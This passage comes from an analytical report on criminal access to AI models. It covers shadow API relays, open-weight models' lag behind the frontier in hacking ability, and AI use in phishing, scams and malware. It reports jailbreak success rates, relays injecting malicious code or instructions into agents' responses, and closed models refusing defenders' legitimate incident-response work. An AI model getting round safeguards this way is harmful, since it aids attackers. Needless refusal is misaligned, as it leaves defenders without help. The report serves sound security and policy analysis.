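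The largest drop in accuracy occurred with a model whose fingerprint matched the official one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money.

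In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT‑6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. For each model they chose 25 questions that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, and asked each question five times. They found suspicious differences at seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large would appear about 7% of the time even if price made no difference, so the evidence that cheap relays are worse is suggestive but not strong. Zhang and colleagues had found no relation between price and quality across their 24 combinations.

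Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, and six relays showed differences both times. Altered instructions or settings could also cause these differences, so they do not prove that a relay swapped the model. The test can also miss a swap. When the researchers simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to a weaker OpenAI model, they detected the swap only 4% of the time.

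Some low prices were also misleading. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and for identical requests five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the five and confirmed that customers paid for the extra tokens.

This slightly supports the providers' claim, because some criminals who think they have bought access to a frontier model are using something weaker. But 11 of the 20 relays showed no suspicious difference in the first round, so a criminal who tries several can probably find one that provides the advertised model. The sample also left out relays that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English version, and criminals may prefer those.

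Buyers cannot count on fewer refusals either. Zhang and colleagues tried several known jailbreaks and rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. With one jailbreak, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the shadow versions about 0.67. With another, GPT‑5‑mini scored 0.02 officially and 0.04 through one of the services. The relays in both studies sold models that ordinary customers can use, so they weaken the controls on those models but are not evidence that criminals can buy the more permissive versions reserved for vetted defenders.

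### The seller can read everything

Encryption protects a request on its way to the relay and again on its way to the provider, but the relay has to decrypt it in between. The relay's operator can therefore read and change everything that passes through.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 relays and collected 400 free ones to look for operators who abuse this position. Nine of the 428 (about 2%) inserted malicious code into the answers, 17 (about 4%) touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a planted wallet. These shares are small, but the consequences can be serious when a coding agent runs whatever code it receives.

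Wu and colleagues found no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses, but their requests were simple and contained no credentials to steal, so the relays may have had nothing worth attacking. Four of the 20 relays did return instructions for the user's software to act on, even when the researchers had explicitly forbidden this.

An honest relay can expose its customers too. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys that relay operators might add to their supply. The decoys handled 2 billion tokens, and the researchers could see 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 sessions, the coding agent was already running in a mode that lets it act without asking the user.

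The seller may therefore hold a record of a criminal customer's targets, tools and half-finished plans. Qian reports that some Chinese developers warn of fraud and blackmail based on leaked requests. Police who seized a relay's servers might learn more from them than the provider could. But they might not learn the customer's name, because many sellers take cryptocurrency and ask for no personal details, according to Okta.

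*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running relays inside hardware that the operator cannot look into. This would protect criminals as much as honest customers, and an operator who profits from selling the records would have no reason to install it.

### Can providers stop anonymous resale?

One remedy is to make resellers identify their own customers. Providers could require this in their contracts with authorised resellers, or governments could require it by law. American bills have so far had other aims. For example, a bill from US Representative Gottheimer (2026) would impose know-your-customer rules on cloud companies to find out whether certain foreign entities are using American data centres to train models, rather than to identify who is buying answers from a finished model.

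A second bill comes closer, as it would direct the government to identify foreign actors who copy American models and the suppliers of fraudulent accounts who help them, according to congress.wiki's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that the penalties could include a trade blacklist and financial sanctions. Because the bill is about copying, it might not cover a relay that served only fraudsters. congress.wiki also warns that the government could wrongly identify harmless organisations and individuals.

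Legal duties would work best on companies that have something to lose. They would make authorised resellers less useful to criminals and easier to tell apart from unauthorised ones. Grey-market sellers are harder to reach. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one had a valid company registration. Providers already forbid unauthorised resale, and a law adds little if nobody can find the seller.

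Providers can detect resale without finding the seller. Google suggests that they look for network data associated with pooling software. Anthropic looks for coordinated activity across accounts and shares technical clues with other AI companies and cloud platforms. These methods can reveal that a group of accounts belongs to a relay even if no single account looks suspicious. But a legitimate business with hundreds of staff behind one gateway can look much the same. Even when a provider identifies a relay correctly, it cuts off the students along with the fraudster and still doesn't know which user was the fraudster.

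The remaining option is to make new accounts harder to create. Okta recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up, arguing that nobody can farm or mass-produce passkeys. Okta has seen no passkeys in the fake sign-ups it tracks, but this is weak evidence, because fraudsters have had little reason to use them while most services let people register without one. Okta accepts that a determined person could still open an account.

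Face and document checks raise the cost further, though Qian reports that suppliers respond by recruiting real people in poorer countries to pass them. The closest available price comes from an earlier black market in iris scans, where a verified identity sold for under $30. If passing an account check cost a relay $30, farming free credit would lose money, because a $100 credit resold at 5% to 15% of its value brings in only $5 to $15. A relay that shares out a $200 monthly subscription could easily afford the $30, particularly if the account lasted several months.

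Strict sign-up checks would therefore probably remove the cheapest relays first and raise prices at the others. That would hurt students more than criminals who expect to make thousands from fraud. Lenhard expects some abuse to move to companies that build products on top of the models, such as customer-service chatbots that strangers can use for free.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest reducing demand for the relays through academic discounts and sponsored access for researchers. Where the law allows it, this would give honest customers a reason to leave the relays, and the criminals who stayed would have fewer users to hide among.

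## How quickly do open-weight models catch up?

Criminals who download an open-weight model can use it without going through a provider, unlike those who rely on stolen accounts or relays. The open-weight lag is the number of months between a closed model first reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Several organisations measured this lag for hacking capabilities during 2026.

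### AISI's measurement of July 2026

AISI made its first public estimate of the lag in July. It tested two models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. For each, AISI looked for closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus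 4.6 and GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test used simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to carry out a whole attack without help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier even when released.

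AISI combined these results to estimate a lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given a lag of six to ten months. AISI puts less weight on the cyber ranges, because it has only a few and because a stalled attack is hard to interpret. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan.

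The method biases the estimated lag in both directions. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for its tests, so it probably underestimated them slightly. But it measured the lag on the day each open-weight model came out, when the lag is shortest. Suppose a new open-weight model comes out every three months and matches a closed one from four months before. The lag is four months on release day, grows to seven, and drops back to four when the next model arrives. A criminal who downloads the best open-weight model on a random day will usually be behind by more than the published figure.

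Open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at the prices that the developers themselves advertise:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens on a cyber range | Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 |
| 100 million tokens on a cyber range | Opus 4.5, about $85 | V4-Pro, $1.19 |
| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
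| A narrow task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | V4-Pro, $0.28 |

On the easier tasks, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. The lower price helps an attacker who has thousands of possible targets and needs to breach only a few, but not one who needs to complete a task that V4-Pro cannot do. V4-Pro got less far on the ranges.

### What other tests found

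The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the AI safety research firm Lyptus Research, which used 291 tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. The study found that open-weight models were 5.7 months behind, in the middle of AISI's range. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found in its own tests that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. GLM-5.2's ability across all subjects was closer to that of GPT‑5.2, which was six months old.

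Averages like these can hide a large difference at the top of the scale. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it was better than GLM-5.2. On average it reached step 17 of The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it finished the attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes also asked it to write attacks for 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best American models gained full control of the target for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

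That difference did not last long. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, just under five months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that unrestricted models are dangerous. But the research group Epoch AI used the model and reached a similar view. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing. The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 of spending, according to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026).

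How far behind GLM-5.3 was depends a lot on the test. Z.ai's own figures suggest no lag on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed it six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specially on hacking exercises, which may have raised its score on some tests more than on others. Practising one kind of task helps less on an index built from several tests, so the estimate of six to seven months is probably the better guide to general hacking ability. The CyberGym result may be more relevant for an attacker who only wants to find known flaws.

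AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) provides the newest measurement. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. On three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June. The lag was four months to Kimi's release and five to the publication of its weights. The five-month figure matters more for criminals who want to avoid a provider. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July.

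| Open-weight models | Test | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | 4 to 5 | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Almost 7 | AISI |
| Lyptus Research's selection | 291 tasks | 5.7 | The Decoder |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's hacking tests | 4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 | Barry |
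| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new cyber ranges | 4 to 5 | AISI |

Measures of general ability give slightly shorter lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across subjects since January 2026, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. The evidence for a lag of about half a year or a little less in hacking is fairly good, since several groups found it using different tasks. It is much less clear whether the lag is still shrinking.

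### Why a shorter lag need not mean a smaller gap

A lag measures time, but a contest between an attacker and a defender depends on the difference in what their models can do. If models improve faster, each month of lag represents a larger difference.

AISI measures hacking ability with a time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert would take. Suppose that the time horizon of the best closed model doubles every *d* months, and that open-weight models are *L* months behind. Over *L* months the frontier doubles *L*/*d* times, so the best closed model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

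2^(*L*/*d*).

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives two of AISI's estimates for *d*. The institute estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7. The middle of the 2025 range for the lag is eight months, which with the earlier doubling time gives a factor of exactly 2. The middle of the July 2026 range is 5.5 months, which with the later doubling time gives about 2.25. On these figures, the lag fell by almost a third while the gap in ability grew slightly. Lyptus Research estimates both the lag and the doubling time since 2024 at 5.7 months, which again gives a factor of 2.

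These calculations are only illustrations, because both the lag and the doubling time are uncertain. Even with the doubling time fixed at 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months gives factors from 1.8 to 2.8. Comparing the gap over time is also difficult because AISI's February estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so it partly corrects the November estimate and does not just show that progress sped up afterwards. If ability was doubling every 4.7 months throughout 2025, a lag of eight months was worth a factor of about 3.25, and the gap has narrowed since then. The lag alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the gap has stayed the same.

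The formula also assumes smooth growth, but frontier progress has been uneven. Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 were well above the 4.7-month trend in the spring of 2026, and AISI could not say whether this was a single jump or a faster trend. After a jump, the gap is very wide for some months, then closes almost at once when an open-weight model makes the same jump.

For some attackers, neither the lag nor the factor matters very much. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in April, and it succeeded in six of ten attempts. Three months later, Kimi K3 managed one in ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if somebody directed it and gave it a way in. A criminal targeting such companies loses nothing when a newer closed model learns to break into better-defended ones. A commentary in Lawfare goes further, arguing that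 open-weight models are now extremely useful for attacks and that governments are right to think they can no longer reserve AI's offensive abilities for people with good intentions. That is true of the abilities open-weight models already have, but it does not follow that governments will be unable to reserve the next set.

### How far the frontier has moved

Open-weight models still lacked considerable abilities in late 2026. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that when AISI compared models in July, GPT‑5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5. AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol never solved it, while both Astra models solved it in every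 run they completed.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm and a review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. GPT‑6 Astra solved it in all 11 attempts, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT‑6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

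The test was still easier than a real break-in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. But GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the test was hard enough to separate the two generations. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found a smaller but still large difference on other tasks. GPT‑6 Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. On real software and hardware, GPT‑6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges and GPT‑5.6 Sol solved 17%, but neither solved any in the most difficult category.

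Open-weight models have not yet made this jump. AISI reports that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed its hardest range. The best closed models therefore succeed on that test every time and the best open-weight models never do, even though the open-weight lag is about the same as in July.

If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model should match GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from past lags, and AISI warned in July that those do not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat a sudden jump. They have now repeated one, with GLM-5.3 coming close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). That makes another success somewhat more likely, but a single case is weak evidence for a forecast.

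### What happens to the safeguards

When a capability reaches open-weight models, it usually has weaker safeguards than it had in frontier models. SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 a series of hacking tasks, and gave GLM-5.2 a set of biology tasks that could help either medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in either set. Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test.

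GLM-5.2 has some safeguards. CAISI found that it seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which implies that it blocked some. But it helped develop attacks, and resistance to jailbreaks offers little protection once people run the model themselves.

Closed models can be jailbroken too, though their developers can still repair them. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

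Z.ai seems to have taken safeguards more seriously with its next model, GLM-5.3. Because of the model's hacking ability, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it worked on safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. This arrangement was much like American providers' tiered access programmes. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release. The extra work on safeguards does not appear to have achieved much. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

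Weak safeguards also benefit defenders. Axios reports that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help. For a defender who has not passed a provider's vetting, a slightly older model that answers may be more useful than a newer one that refuses.

People who want a model with no refusals can look for an uncensored fine-tune, but it will lag as far behind as the model it was made from. Removing GLM-5.2's refusals changes which requests it answers but does not teach it new skills, so it cannot turn the model into Kimi K3.1 Pro. The fine-tune may even be a little further behind, since somebody has to make it after the weights come out.

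It is harder to say how much ability a model loses when it is altered to stop refusing. In principle it could keep nearly all of it, because knowing how to do something is different from declining to do it, but careless retraining can damage abilities that have nothing to do with refusals. A good test would give the original and altered models the same tasks and allow for those the original refused. BI.ZONE's disappointing results with popular uncensored models do not answer the question, because a small or old model would write poor attack code with or without its refusals. The question is also becoming less important for hacking. If the unaltered GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's test, a criminal had little reason to risk damaging it by altering it.

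### Do criminals run their own models?

*AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026), from the security company Check Point Research, found criminal forum users of all skill levels installing open-weight models to avoid bans and keep their work private. Most were unhappy with the results. They estimated costs of $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted, and three to twelve months for training. They also admitted that the models made a lot of things up without heavy investment. One established seller of attack tools decided that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive" and that commercial models were still useful despite their restrictions.

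Check Point found a second reason to believe them in a legitimate security research project, whose developers had compared how well models write exploit code. Commercial models reliably produced code that compiled, at about three cents per flaw, while models running on the user's own machine often produced broken code.

This evidence is from the first two months of 2026, before GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 existed, and the uncensored models that forum users discussed were already old. Users would probably complain less about quality now, but they might complain more about hardware, because the best open-weight models have become enormous. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time. Using only some of them reduces computation, but the machine still has to store them all. Even compressed to half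 a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill more than 40 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each.

The published lag therefore applies only to people with access to powerful hardware. Someone with one ordinary computer has to use a much smaller model and is further behind the frontier, although nobody seems to have measured how much further for hacking. A criminal can cheaply get access to the large models through a company that hosts them, as most honest users do, but then depends on a provider again, though perhaps a less strict one.

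Attackers can also overcome the obstacles of hardware and cost by running a model on someone else's machines. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an open-weight model running inside cloud systems that intruders had broken into, where no AI company could monitor the requests. Google suspects a group linked to China that spies on medical, academic and military research in North America. This approach requires the skill to take over a cloud environment and run a large model there unnoticed. Google had previously found the same group staying inside some research networks for more than a year, which few ordinary criminals could do.

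Lack of skill is probably the obstacle that will last longest. Hardware gets cheaper, and stolen servers cost the thief nothing, but someone still has to install the model, connect it to attack tools and judge whether the results are right. One skilled person can do this for many others, though. Check Point saw a few people who run local models offering to produce forbidden material for other forum users, which could become a service similar to the repackaged models already on sale. It doubted that these offers would become lasting businesses, because many earlier services had failed to deliver.

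There is less evidence of open-weight models in actual attacks. Axios reports that researchers at Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August. An agent is software that lets a model take actions. An open-source agent can use a closed model, so this finding alone doesn't show that the attackers used open-weight models.

More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that little seemed to have changed and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been open-weight in April. A wave of critical flaws and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written some weeks after the original argument, Lambert (2026) still largely holds that view but admits to being nervous about it, and expects an expensive period of adjustment for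 the software industry.

Neither the quiet month nor the busy one is strong evidence. Criminals need time to learn a new model and build tools around it, and victims may take months to discover a break-in, so five weeks with little public harm was to be expected either way. Disclosed flaws can also rise because defenders are finding and fixing more of them. Lambert points out that an attacker with a working Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a hostile website and then use whatever the attack collects.

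### Does distillation shorten the lag?

Companies often use distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. Google Threat Intelligence Group explains that distilling someone else's model lets a developer make progress faster and at a much lower cost. Providers' terms forbid distilling their models without permission.

If distillation is a major reason for the short lag, access controls could both keep individual criminals away from a model and delay the open-weight model that would make those controls irrelevant. This argument depends on three claims, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

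People are known to try to copy AI models' abilities from their outputs. Google found one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, apparently to reproduce that reasoning in languages other than English. Google detected the campaign in progress and says it reduced the damage. Most of the attempts Google saw came from companies and researchers around the world. Anthropic traced far larger campaigns to three AI companies.

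It is much less certain that particular open-weight models came from distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, the model's developer, did not respond. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable to train Kimi K3. The accusations come from a security firm and a government that competes with China, and neither article describes conclusive evidence.

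The dates also limit what Fable could have contributed. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and withdrew it for part of that month, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That left Moonshot enough time to use Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but most of Kimi K3's abilities must have come from somewhere else.

The argument depends most on how many months distillation saves, which nobody has shown. The Decoder offers indirect evidence. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking. That pattern would be expected if Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests and would have left few such answers to copy. If this is right, safeguards protect against a future open-weight model as well as against today's users.

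But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and the pattern does not hold for Z.ai, the other leading open-weight developer. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. By The Decoder's explanation, heavy distillation from guarded models should have had the opposite result. The explanation fits GLM-5.3 even less well. That model came close to Mythos Preview, but only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai is unlikely to have collected many of its answers. GLM-5.3 could have learned from other closed models, but Z.ai says it let the model practise hacking in controlled environments.

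Distillation therefore probably helps open-weight developers with general skills that hacking requires, such as programming, while the most dangerous abilities may come largely from the developers' own training. Stopping the relays and false accounts that supply distillers might lengthen the lag by some unknown amount. A developer with enough computing power could still build practice networks and train a model on them.

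## For which crimes does the strongest model matter?

Keeping criminals away from a frontier model prevents a crime only if the crime needs something that free or cheap models can't already do. Suppose a crime requires ability *a*, the best model the criminal can easily get has ability *o*, and the frontier model has ability *f*. Access controls can then prevent the crime only when

*o* < *a* ≤ *f*.

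If the ability a crime requires (*a*) is no higher than the open-weight model's ability (*o*), the criminal can use that cheaper model. If *a* is higher than the frontier model's ability (*f*), even the frontier model isn't good enough. The strongest model therefore matters only for crimes that fall between the two. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about half a year, so they will soon be good enough for those crimes too.

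The value of *o* depends on the criminal, because few people can run the largest open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the risk from those models comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A ransomware group with its own servers may therefore have a much better fallback than a fraudster with a laptop.

Many crimes also have no sharp threshold. A fraudster can write a scam letter with a poor model, or with none, and a better model may simply bring more replies. The value of those replies depends on what else limits the criminal. If a gang already finds 50 victims a month and has only enough false bank accounts to launder the money of 50, better letters add nothing to its income.

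### Phishing

Phishing needs fluent text and, if it targets a particular person, a few facts about them. In 2023 people were still better at phishing than models. SecurityWeek cites an IBM test from that year in which 14% of recipients clicked on a human-written email and 11% on an AI-written one. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in a study with 112 participants, GPT‑4's emails got clicks from 30% to 44%, while emails people wrote using a set of persuasion rules got 69% to 79%.

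The gap had closed by the next generation of models. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT‑4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, to research 101 volunteers online and write to them. The volunteers expected marketing emails. The AI's emails and those written by human experts each got clicks from 54% of recipients, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails. But each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could have missed quite a large difference between the AI and the experts.

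A much larger experiment tested what a criminal can do without a frontier model. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) targeted all 7,741 staff of a German university as part of its security training. Small open-weight models, running on one graphics chip, read up to five web pages about each person and wrote a personal email. The model that wrote the emails had first learned the format from examples by GPT‑4o. For comparison, a phishing researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, with seven minutes for each, and other staff received one of two generic emails.

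| Type of email | Number sent | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, by AI | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Personal, by a human expert | 100 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by humans | 2,166 | 4.1% |

The researchers conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the people who got a generic email had no public information online and may have differed in other ways. About 600 people with public information online also got generic emails, and roughly 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.7.

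The low cost is more striking. Each AI email cost about three cents, so a click cost about 30 cents, whereas the expert spent nearly half an hour per click. Click rates might be higher elsewhere, since the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. But the university also let the emails through its spam filter, though that may not have made much difference, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

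A stronger model might raise a criminal's click rate to about the expert's 24.2%. In a small trial, ChatGPT also compiled better profiles than the local models did. But a criminal with a 10% click rate can get as many clicks as the expert by sending 2.4 times as many emails, at three cents each. Frontier access would be worth more to someone trying to deceive the only two people at a company who can approve a large payment, because sending them more emails can't make up for a weak one.

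Claims that AI phishing is rapidly becoming more persuasive need some care. SecurityWeek reports that Hoxhunt, a security training company, found a 55% improvement in AI's performance against human experts between 2023 and March 2025, from 31% less effective to 24% more effective. But clicks on AI emails fell slightly, from 2.9% to 2.78%, according to Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt's research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025). The AI overtook the experts because clicks on the experts' emails fell from 4.2% to 2.25%.

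In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants were less suspicious of AI-written emails than of real phishing emails, and least suspicious of the more personal ones. The study measured opinions, which people don't always act on.

Criminals seem to have adopted AI-written phishing already. According to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds*, AI wrote under 5% of the attacks Hoxhunt saw for most of 2025, but 56% of those reported in December. Defenders may not need the strongest model either. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of the phishing emails in a set of 381 messages, with no false alarms.

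### Scams that take weeks

In a romance scam, the criminal befriends the victim over weeks of messages before suggesting a fraudulent investment. A model used for this has to remember the conversation and seem to care. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) had 22 people chat for a week with two partners, one human and one an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT‑4o. The participants believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% agreed when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did.

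That is a difference of about six people in a group of 22. The experiment shows that models from early 2025 could already win a stranger's trust. But the human partners had only six hours of training and recommended a different app, so we can't conclude from it that AI is better than a practised scammer.

The team also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of trafficking. All 34 they asked about AI said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. These criminals therefore use a provider's service, but its safeguards can detect little because a request such as making a message sound warmer is harmless in itself. When the researchers ran romance-scam conversations through three popular content filters, the filters flagged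 none of them.

In one scam operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did messaging that AI could take over. Insiders said the main obstacle to automating this work was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than a model. A cheaper model would therefore change this business more than a stronger one. Senior staff handle the money laundering and the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums. Insiders considered both too important to leave to a machine.

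### Voices and faces

Voice impersonation depends on speech software, which is separate from the frontier language models that providers restrict. Those models can at most supply the script. Good speech software is already widespread. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* reports that cloned voices can sound as realistic as recordings of people.

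*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) asked 1,768 people to tell real voice recordings from fakes made by 138 systems. Listeners were about as good at spotting fakes as in a 2021 study, but they recognised genuine voices only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7%. People have apparently become more suspicious of all voices, which may protect some victims but also makes honest calls harder to trust.

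Rapid7 found criminals selling face swaps, cloned voices and complete packages for passing a bank's remote identity check. The accounts they open this way can receive stolen money, so the technology helps with laundering as well as deception. Criminals could in principle try the same packages on an AI provider's selfie check, although Rapid7 describes no such case. Rapid7 recommends countering impersonation by confirming payments through a second channel. For example, an employee can call the real manager on a known number, which can expose the fraud even if the imitation is perfect.

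### Routine malware

Most criminal programming is ordinary programming, and much of the AI in recent malware is unimpressive. Two recent malicious programs, for example, did not need a frontier model. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one, an Android program that sends a description of the phone's screen to Gemini 2.5 Flash‑Lite, a small and inexpensive model, which works out where to tap. The other, linked to Russia, contains filler code, probably written by an AI to make the program look harmless, that checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times.

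A beginner who wants a complete program from a single request might benefit from a better model, since the uncensored models BI.ZONE tested in mid-2026 couldn't produce one. But beginners can also buy or copy malware that already works. They still have to get it onto victims' machines, avoid detection and make money from what it collects.

### Break-ins run by AI agents

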